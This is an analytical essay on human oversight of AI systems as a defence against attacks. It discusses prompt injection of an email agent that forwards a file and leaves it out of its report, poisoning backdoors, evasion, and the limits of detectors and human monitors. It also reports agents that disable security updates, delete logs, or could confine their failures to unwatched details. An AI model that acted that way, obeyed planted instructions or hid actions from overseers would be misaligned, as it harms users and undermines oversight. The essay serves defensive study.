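# Human oversight of AI systems as a safeguard against cyberattacks and anomalous behaviour

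## Human oversight, attacks on AI systems and the signs attacks leave

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned task of monitoring the system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. Organisations use it to guard against many kinds of failure, including inaccurate medical findings and discriminatory decisions. It can also help with security, because an attack often makes an AI system behave strangely, and a person monitoring it may notice and stop the system before the damage spreads. The likelihood of this depends a good deal on what the attack changes and where the change is visible.

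Suppose a user asks an email assistant to sort her inbox. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. One message it reads contains a stranger's instruction to the assistant to forward a private file to an outside address. The assistant forwards the file, sorts the rest of the mail and reports that the inbox is sorted. The report is true but doesn't mention the forwarded file.

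The user sees only the assistant's reply, which contains no sign of trouble. If she opens her sent folder, she may find the forwarded message. An administrator could find the same step in the action log, which records every tool the assistant used, if he reads that far. A colleague might recognise the file when it turns up somewhere it should not be, perhaps weeks later. Any of them could notice the problem, but they look at different things, and the company may have told none of them that watching the assistant is their job.

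### Who counts as an overseer, and when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is the continuing observation of the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on a risk that monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process, passing the case to someone else, or having the system retrained or redesigned. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the task, so a colleague who finds a leaked file by chance is not an overseer. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a person who watches attentively but has no means of stopping anything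 does not meet that standard.

The email user is a harder case. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes users from overseers. For example, a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot is its user, and the staff who monitor the conversation for danger are the overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents blur this distinction because they ask their own users to approve actions before carrying them out. These requests, called approval prompts, give users an overseer's task whether or not they have the training or time for it.

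Oversight can take place before an action, during operation or afterwards. If approval had been required beforehand, the assistant would have shown the user the outgoing message and waited. Approval can prevent the harm altogether, but the user judges one step at a time and sees only what the prompt displays. During operation, a person can watch the system and stop it midway, which requires someone to be present and attentive the whole time. Afterwards, a reviewer reads logs, outputs or complaints. The reviewer can take as long as the case needs and compare many cases, but by then the file has already been sent. Ditz and colleagues note that "human oversight", in the strict sense, usually refers to oversight during operation, although people also take part in design and in the later inspection of failures. In guidance on using AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026),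 the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends all three: human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour, and records that allow people to trace and reverse what it did.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewing outputs alone is enough, since agents make errors in patterns that such review does not catch. They also doubt that testing before release can cover everything, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take. They conclude that somebody has to assess the agent's actions while it runs.

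Monitoring at any stage depends on cues. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The cue has to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. No cue reaches the email user in time. The administrator has the cue in his log, but he may overlook it among hundreds of entries, or he may see it and assume that the user had asked for the file to be sent. Which cues exist depends on the attack.

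### Four kinds of attack

Poisoning happens before the system goes into use. An attacker inserts or alters some of the data from which a model learns, often to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it; 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. Any reader would notice it, but a subtler effect would be harder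 for an overseer to detect. The team also altered the data used to fine-tune a finished model, which then complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor because the output shows no obvious change without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, counts a backdoor as stealthy when a defender has difficulty noticing the changed behaviour or eliciting it in an audit, and when only the intended trigger activates it.

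An attacker can exploit a model's weaknesses without changing the model, by slightly altering an image, a sound or a record so that the model gives a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a right one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and mentions stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane. The attack shows up as a wrong output, which an overseer can recognise only by knowing the right one. This is easy for a stop sign in plain view but much harder for a credit score or a faint shadow on a scan. If the system controls a machine, the error also has a physical effect, so a passenger may feel the car swerve without seeing how the vision system interpreted the road. Checking the input may not reveal the attack, because people often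 cannot perceive the alteration.

The attack on the email assistant is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads and the system obeys it as an instruction. NIST attributes the weakness to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker needs no access to the system, only to a message or web page that it will read, and the person harmed is often the user. The attack changes the system's actions, so signs of it should be sought in the action log, as the final reply may look entirely normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply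 gave no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks for her urgent mail, and a fake marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Real attackers would know less about their target than the participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks like these. An automated judge decided whether a reply gave the attack away, so the results show that agents can be made to give clean-looking replies, but not how many users would have become suspicious. Dziemian and colleagues consider the action log too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice.

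Falsified sensor data can affect AI systems that run physical equipment. Suppose an AI controller operates a pump based on a water tank's level gauge, and an attacker replaces the gauge's readings with false ones. Unlike misreading a stop sign, this isn't a model error. The controller responds correctly to the false readings, so its output and action log look normal even though its decisions are wrong for the tank's actual level. The signs of the attack are physical, such as water on the floor or a pump that sounds wrong. An overseer whose screen uses the same gauge sees the same false level.

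### Attacks and faults

Anomalous behaviour is any behaviour that departs from what the system normally does or has permission to do, and much of it has ordinary causes rather than attacks. Components break, power fails, and models drift, meaning that their behaviour or accuracy changes over time because the inputs have changed or a supplier has changed the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of monitoring failures, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, when developers found that the model followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring alert fired. The change came to light about a week after it began, through posts on developer forums by users who had no oversight role but knew how the model used to behave.

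An agent may also exceed its authority without anyone directing it to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which disables security updates to avoid restarts. In another of its examples, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The two cases look much alike to an overseer, since in both an agent with valid permissions weakens the organisation's defences during a routine job. Only in the second did a person intend this, and a record of the agent's actions may not show that. Malfunctions and attacks can also combine. In another scenario from the guidance, a small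 coordination flaw overloads a group of agents, and in the resulting confusion one of them picks a malicious tool that feeds it harmful instructions.

Measurements are ambiguous in the same way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) notes that an AI system's inputs can shift because a company has launched a new product or because an attacker is flooding the system with chosen phrases. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alert when recordings differ from those used to build a detector of fake speech. Both fake recordings and harmless changes in genuine ones set it off. By contrast, *USAD* (2026) compared an ordinary change of photographs with a standard attack on an image classifier, and its statistics distinguished the two almost perfectly. However, the attack in that test produced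 a much larger shift than the harmless change did, and an overseer cannot count on such a difference.

Overseers need to distinguish faults from attacks because the two require different responses. An overseer who believes the problem is a fault will try to repair it by replacing the component, narrowing the agent's permissions or retraining the model on recent data. One who believes it is an attack has to cut off the compromised account, preserve the logs as evidence and search for other systems that the attacker reached. The overseer may also face an adaptive attacker, who knows of the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The first step can be the same in both cases, since the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence suggests returning to an earlier version of a model if compromise, poisoning or drift is suspected. After that, a wrong diagnosis can do more harm. Retraining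 is a normal remedy for drift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a study of monitoring in fraud detection, warns that poisoned data can enter the next round of training before anyone discovers it. An overseer who mistakes poisoning for drift may therefore complete the attack by retraining the model on the poisoned data.

### How software looks for attacks

Few organisations would leave all of this to people. An automated detector is software that flags inputs, outputs or actions as suspicious without a person judging each one. It comes in two basic forms.

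One form of detection looks for known patterns. Software compares each new event with a list of things defenders have seen in earlier attacks, such as malicious addresses or telltale phrases. In the email case, the detector can block the message at once if the outside address is on the list, but it will miss an address the attacker registered that morning.

The other form flags behaviour that differs from what the software has learned is normal. The software records how the system behaves over a period that defenders trust, summarises the record as a baseline, measures how far each new event or batch of events lies from it, and raises an alert when the distance passes a threshold. If an assistant had never sent an attachment outside the company, the first one it sent would trigger an alert, even if nobody had seen this attack before. An attachment from an assistant that sends them to clients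 all day would not trigger one.

Deviation from normal behaviour is only a proxy for danger, so monitoring for it can raise false alarms and miss real attacks. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, notes that a model's inputs or predictions can shift measurably with no loss of performance. Fraudsters can also make their transactions resemble legitimate ones. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the input statistics then look intact even though the model's decisions have become unreliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker uses a trusted agent's credentials, the audit logs can look legitimate, and tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect the attack for some time.

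Suppose the email assistant reads 1,000 messages in a week and two contain planted instructions. The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is 0.2%. A detector flags twelve messages, one of which is an attack. The other eleven are false alarms, harmless events flagged as attacks. The attack that the detector didn't flag is a miss. Defenders can lower the detector's threshold to catch it, but this produces more false alarms. The same terms apply to the person who reviews the twelve alerts. If they release the real attack along with the harmless messages, that is also a miss.

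Suppose the missed instruction causes the assistant to forward the file. The overseer cannot trust the assistant's summary of what happened, because it comes from the part under attack. The mail server, however, keeps its own record of outgoing messages, which the assistant does not write. That record is an independent channel, meaning a source of information about the system's state that does not pass through the part under attack. For the water tank, an independent channel could be a second gauge on separate wiring or a look over the rim. People can be such a channel too, and Ditz and colleagues include direct reports from users to overseers among the important signals in many applications. They also warn that oversight gives attackers a new target, so a channel is independent only until an attacker reaches it. Even an accurate server record shows only that an authorised account sent a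 file to an outside address at a certain time. To see that something is wrong, the overseer still has to know, or ask, whether the user wanted it sent.

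## The arguments for and against human monitoring as a security measure

Lawmakers and cyber agencies already want organisations to have people monitor their AI systems, but often with errors in mind rather than attackers. An overseer prepared for accidental failures may not be prepared for deliberate manipulation.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As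 far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

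An overseer who caught an email assistant forwarding a private file to a stranger would be serving the article's purpose, because the assistant is behaving anomalously. But the article does not mention attackers. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Planting instructions in an email is arguably foreseeable misuse, but the wording does not settle this.

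Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Providers must take "technical and organisational measures" against errors and faults. The paragraph on outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance refers only to "technical solutions" and doesn't mention human overseers. Where appropriate, these solutions include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs designed to make the model err. A company could therefore treat oversight as protection against malfunction and leave attacks to software, although nothing in Article 15 or in Article 14, which covers human oversight, stops it from assigning overseers to both.

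Article 26, also in the European Commission's publication, covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help anyone investigating an attack discovered late.

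None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The preamble also treats security as a property of the product. Under it, a system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

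Guidance from cyber agencies is not binding, but it deals more directly with AI agents. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies call human oversight a prerequisite for using agents. They recommend oversight before, during and after an agent's actions, and want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

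In the section on approval, the agencies justify it mostly by the harm an agent's mistakes could do. An agent might wrongly delete important data, so a person should first approve actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. An attacker might want the agent to take the same actions. The agencies recommend holding back every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which could have stopped the patching agent that deleted the firewall logs at an insider's request. Elsewhere they explicitly connect monitoring with attacks, advising operators to track an agent's performance because degraded or unusual performance could mean that somebody has compromised it. They also warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them, so that malicious behaviour goes unnoticed.

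The human oversight section of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI in cyber defence lists prompt injection, evasion, misleading outputs, overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. It advises organisations to verify an AI's outputs against evidence and context before acting on them. In a July notice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentions alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour and mechanisms to halt an agent. The joint guidance gives no figures on how often overseers catch an attack, so its recommendations rest on reasoning about what people can contribute.

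### The case for a human monitor

Gaube and colleagues count "spotting malicious manipulation" among the tasks of human oversight. The argument that people can do this combines five claims, which different authors make for different purposes. An overseer knows the context, can consult an independent channel, can recognise something never seen before, makes different mistakes from the machine and has the authority to stop it. If all five are true, the overseer will catch some attacks that an automated detector misses, but any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

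The claim about context is the most convincing. Gaube and colleagues expect experts to judge outputs using their knowledge of the field and the particular case, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants outputs checked against context. The email assistant's user knows at once that she never asked it to send the file to a stranger, which a detector cannot tell from the message and the address. But the administrator would have to ask her, and an analyst who monitors assistants for several departments knows even less about her work. Context is therefore a good reason to ask the user, or a colleague who knows her work, and a weaker reason to assign someone else to monitor the assistant. Such knowledge can also fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

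An overseer with an independent source of information can check the system's own account against it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, and want agents to have no write access to those logs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". However, software can read a second gauge or a mail server's record as well as a person can, and usually faster. The need for independent evidence is therefore an argument for human monitoring only where the evidence doesn't reach a computer, as with the sound of a pump or a phone call to ask whether an order is genuine. A waterworks offers plenty of such evidence, but an agent that works entirely in files and web services leaves much less, and some of its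 tools may operate outside the area that the organisation monitors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for watching agents as they run on the grounds that it is impossible to test for everything, and Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight required by Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Both arguments show that rules and testing are not enough, but neither shows that people can recognise an attack nobody has seen before. Software that flags departures from a baseline also responds to new attacks, and a person needs some sense of what is normal too. That sense is hard to acquire with agents because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently on different occasions. An overseer who has watched the assistant take many odd but harmless routes may take the forwarded file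 for another of them.

If people and automated detectors make different mistakes, an organisation has reason to use both, even if one is clearly better. A slightly altered stop sign that fools a vision system doesn't fool a driver. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of control so that no single failure compromises the whole system. Gaube and colleagues describe "synergy", in which a person and an AI together perform better than either alone, as the most demanding form of effective oversight. The benefit of using both shrinks when the same thing deceives both, by an amount that can be calculated from the share of attacks that both miss. For example, a falsified gauge misleads both the controller and the overseer, and an adaptive attacker has a strong reason to look for attacks that work on both. People are also more likely to agree with a system's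 decision if they see it before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as anchoring bias.

An overseer's authority to stop an AI system comes from the organisation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a means of halting the system, and Article 26 requires that overseers have the authority they need. Software can also intervene, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Human overseers are most useful when stopping the system would itself cause harm. If a hospital's scheduling system behaves strangely, someone has to weigh a possible attack against a day of cancelled appointments and take responsibility for the decision. An attacker may even want the shutdown, and could cause it by making a healthy system look compromised so that a cautious overseer stops it.

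### What an overseer needs when he suspects an attack

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that human oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, access to relevant knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible for what happens.

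Suppose the administrator finds the forwarded file in the assistant's action log and suspects an attack. He has causal power over the assistant if he can suspend it and withdraw its credentials himself, without waiting for a manager. He has less power over the effects, because he cannot recall the file, though he can warn the people it concerns and replace any passwords it contained.

He also needs to know what the user asked for and which messages the assistant read before it sent the file. If he has never heard of prompt injection, he will probably report a software error. He should know what his intervention will do, because restarting the assistant may erase traces that an investigator needs.

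Self-control allows the overseer to act on his judgement when this is unpleasant. He may become suspicious at the end of a shift, after a series of false alerts, while another department is asking when the assistant will be back. His intentions fit the role if he wants to reduce the risk more than he wants to keep the service running or avoid the embarrassment of a false alarm. Intentions matter particularly in security because some attackers are insiders. If the insider who had the firewall logs deleted also oversaw the patching agent, oversight would fail even if he had all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires. An attacker can defeat oversight by undermining any one of these four conditions.

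The AI Act covers these conditions unevenly. Article 14 gives overseers causal power through the stop button and the option to override an output, and knowledge through the provisions on understanding and interpreting the system. Its provision on automation bias relates to self-control, although a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets requirements for the overseer's intentions or the incentives that shape them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an output from which they benefit. This is hard to arrange for AI agents because the user who approves an action is usually the person who wants the work done.

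### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, raised an objection to human monitoring in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

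Bainbridge thought people badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Operators who rarely control the process themselves also lose the skill to do it, and they lack a detailed sense of its current state. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If the computer uses more factors than they can and works faster, they cannot check its decisions one by one, and at best can judge whether the results look acceptable. She added that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until operators can no longer bring the problem under control.

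She was writing about breakdowns, but her argument applies at least as well to attacks. For most overseers, an attack is a rare event in a long stretch of normal operation. Unlike a breakdown, it can also be deliberately timed, such as for a night shift or the middle of another emergency.

An alternative to constant human monitoring is to have software monitor the system and call a person only when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge thought that automatic alarms had to take over the search for unlikely abnormalities, but she asked who would notice if the alarm system was not working properly. The same problem arises when an automated detector misses an attack, because no alarm sounds and the overseer has no particular reason to look. This arrangement lets people save their attention for alerts, but it makes them much less likely to catch what the software misses.

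Her own remedies were regular periods of manual control and simulator training to keep operators in practice. She acknowledged that no one can simulate unknown faults, so simulators can teach general strategies but not the specific response. Her paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Human oversight can still be useful, then, but it is hardly the cheap safeguard that organisations may hope for. Manual practice also has no obvious equivalent for some AI agents. Filling a tank by hand for an hour keeps an operator in practice, whereas an employee who sorts her own email for an hour keeps up her knowledge of the mail but learns little about how the AI assistant behaves under attack.

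### Green's objection and Laux's reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they have two flaws. First, they ask people to do things that, on the available evidence, people cannot do, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it in the right cases. Second, because the policies assume that oversight works, they lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame can then shift from the agency and the supplier to the employee responsible for oversight.

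Suppose a company knows that its agent sometimes obeys planted instructions. It adds an approval prompt, advises users to check each action and releases the product. When an attack succeeds, the log records that the user clicked "approve". The prompt may have made the release look responsible while doing little to prevent the attack. Mitchell and colleagues write that users currently bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents but have virtually none of the mechanisms they would need. Gaube and colleagues, who otherwise favour human oversight, warn that a poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

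The two flaws Green identifies do not apply equally well to security. His evidence about what people can do comes from decisions such as risk assessments, where the right answer is often uncertain even afterwards. An unexpected file in the sent folder may be easier to recognise than a slightly wrong risk score, so people could be better at noticing some attacks than his evidence suggests. His point about legitimacy applies more readily because it depends on how organisations assign responsibility, and an approval prompt differs little from a caseworker's signature in that respect.

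Green proposes an institutional alternative. An agency that wants to use an algorithm should first justify the use and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve the case before the agency adopts the algorithm. Applied to security, this would require a company to show, before relying on human overseers, that they catch attacks.

Johann Laux starts from much the same evidence about unreliable overseers in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but he gives them a larger role. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers, demand reasons and allow courts to review decisions because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux proposes that organisations build the same distrust into the oversight of AI, through principles including justification, periodic mandates,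 collective decisions, accountability and transparency. In the email case, the administrator might have to give a reason for dismissing an alert and share the decision with a colleague. He would hold the post for a limited time, and someone outside his team could inspect the records.

The AI Act already contains one such rule. When a remote biometric identification system reports a match, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify it separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

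Requiring a second reviewer works well against carelessness and divided loyalties, and it makes things harder for a malicious insider, who has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It also makes it harder to blame a single employee. But two people who read the same falsified gauge are no better informed than one. Collective decisions also take time, while an AI agent can forward a file in seconds. Laux designed his principles for fallible overseers, and they offer no special protection against an attacker who has studied the procedure and knows which cases go to a second reviewer.

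Laux's reply does not supply the evidence that Green demands either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and that someone has been trained to use it. To find out whether that person would press it in time, the inspector would have to stage an attack, which neither Article 14 nor Article 15 expressly requires.

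### Whether overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also hand over the work that would have maintained their expertise, and people new to a task may never acquire it. The paper cites research in which some experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time while the agent works properly, but if someone has hijacked it, the plan on the screen may no longer match what it does.

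Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user signals such as approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less attentive. An agent that could predict which details people rarely inspect could confine its failures to those details. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential risk, and the evidence they cite supports the individual links better than the loop as a whole.

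The evidence for lost skills also requires caution, because much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work. It includes developers' reports of boredom and fading attention, studies of overreliance, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The concern is reasonable for users who are also overseers, the group Mitchell and colleagues focus on. A security analyst who watches an agent but still does her own investigations might keep her skills, but she would still face the vigilance problem Bainbridge described.

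Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents' capabilities are growing so quickly. The difference between the two tools shows only that adapting to agents would be harder. Finding out whether people do adapt would take studies lasting months or years.

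Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users rarely study explanations in detail and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No interface can make up for a session that has gone on too long. And in an attack, the explanation may come from the compromised agent.

Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers succeed in aligning AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. They add that training on users' preferences cannot replace oversight if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less vigilant. Even fully aligned systems would remain vulnerable to some attacks. For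 example, the water tank's controller could share its owners' goals and still flood the building if an attacker falsified the water level reading.

The mechanisms that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, address fatigue and lost skill. They do less about speed, because agents produce actions faster than even rested, well-trained people can meaningfully review them. An organisation could slow the agent to a pace that people can follow, but it would lose much of the benefit of using one. It could instead sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and reserve human judgement for the few that are consequential, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. Someone then has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and an attack made up entirely of other actions would never reach a human for approval.

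## Calculations and tests of what automated detection misses

An attack made up of small, routine actions may never trigger an approval prompt, but software can still check each one. Whether this is enough depends on how often the software is right. Attacks are so rare that most of the events flagged by even a very accurate detector are harmless. In tests, detectors did very well against familiar attacks but badly against people trying to evade them.

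### What software does better than people

A detector can check a message before an AI agent acts on it. It applies the same test to the ten-thousandth message as to the first, and is not subject to the half-hour limit on human attention that Bainbridge described.

Some systems already produce more activity than people could review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly released model, describes automated monitoring that runs whenever customers' copies of the model use tools. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, not for outside attackers, but the problem of scale is the same. OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own coding work and counted the flags for serious misbehaviour. Reviewing those tasks at five minutes each would take one person more than 4,500 hours, or over two years of full-time work.

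Software is also good at recognising attacks that resemble earlier ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts with which a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules, and 19,650 harmless requests, all from February to December 2023. The team trained a detector on the first month of labelled data, then retrained it every week on newer prompts, using the detector's own verdicts as labels. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of the harmless requests, doing as well as a detector that the team retrained every week on human labels.

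Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two language models on emails containing 4,300 prompt injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. They asked the models to summarise the emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, while a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection flagged only 54.6%. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, so the extra training stopped no additional attacks in this test, but an overseer relying on the second model's alerts would have learned of far fewer attempts. The figures do not show how many harmless emails the models would have flagged.

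### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can give an overseer many alerts when the number of harmless events is very large, so its effect on the overseer depends on the base rate.

Call the base rate p, the share of attacks that the detector flags d, and the share of harmless events that it flags f. Out of N events, Np are attacks, and the detector flags Npd of them. The remaining N(1 − p) events are harmless, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. To get the probability that an alert is real, divide the flagged attacks by all flagged events. N cancels out:

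P(attack | alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate when they judge probabilities intuitively.

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them attacks, and its detector flags 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. On an average day it flags 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events, so only about 1% of the roughly 1,010 alerts are real attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

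Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the detector flagged all ten attacks, still only about 1% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as these figures for the same company show:

| Harmless events flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,010 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 84 hours |
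| 0.01% | 110 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 20 | 50% | under 2 hours |

Axelsson imagined a much smaller installation, with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. For about two-thirds of alerts to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on no more than one event in 100,000, even if it caught both intrusions. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% of alerts would be real. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. When he compared published test results with the one-in-100,000 requirement, several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

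He had to assume how many false alarms a person would tolerate, because nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection. Judging from research on power stations and other industrial plants, he thought most operators would have stopped trusting a detector by the time half its alarms were false.

The workload also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson grouped ten log records into one event, since an intrusion usually leaves traces in several records. The 84-hour estimate is based on examining every alert separately, but if a detector flags the same harmless newsletter 300 times, a reviewer can dismiss all 300 alerts together. Studies of working security teams give a better idea of real alert volumes than a calculation like this.

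The low base rate of attacks also means that an overseer cannot tell from a run of days without alerts whether the detector is working. The company's detector misses one attack every ten days, so almost every event it leaves unflagged is harmless. But even if it missed every attack, about 99.999% of the events it left unflagged would be harmless.

### Adding a person who reviews the alerts

If a reviewer examined the 1,010 alerts with the accuracy found in a drone experiment, she would confirm 78% of the real attacks and dismiss 84% of the false alarms. These rates are only illustrative, because reviewing an agent's alerts is a different task.

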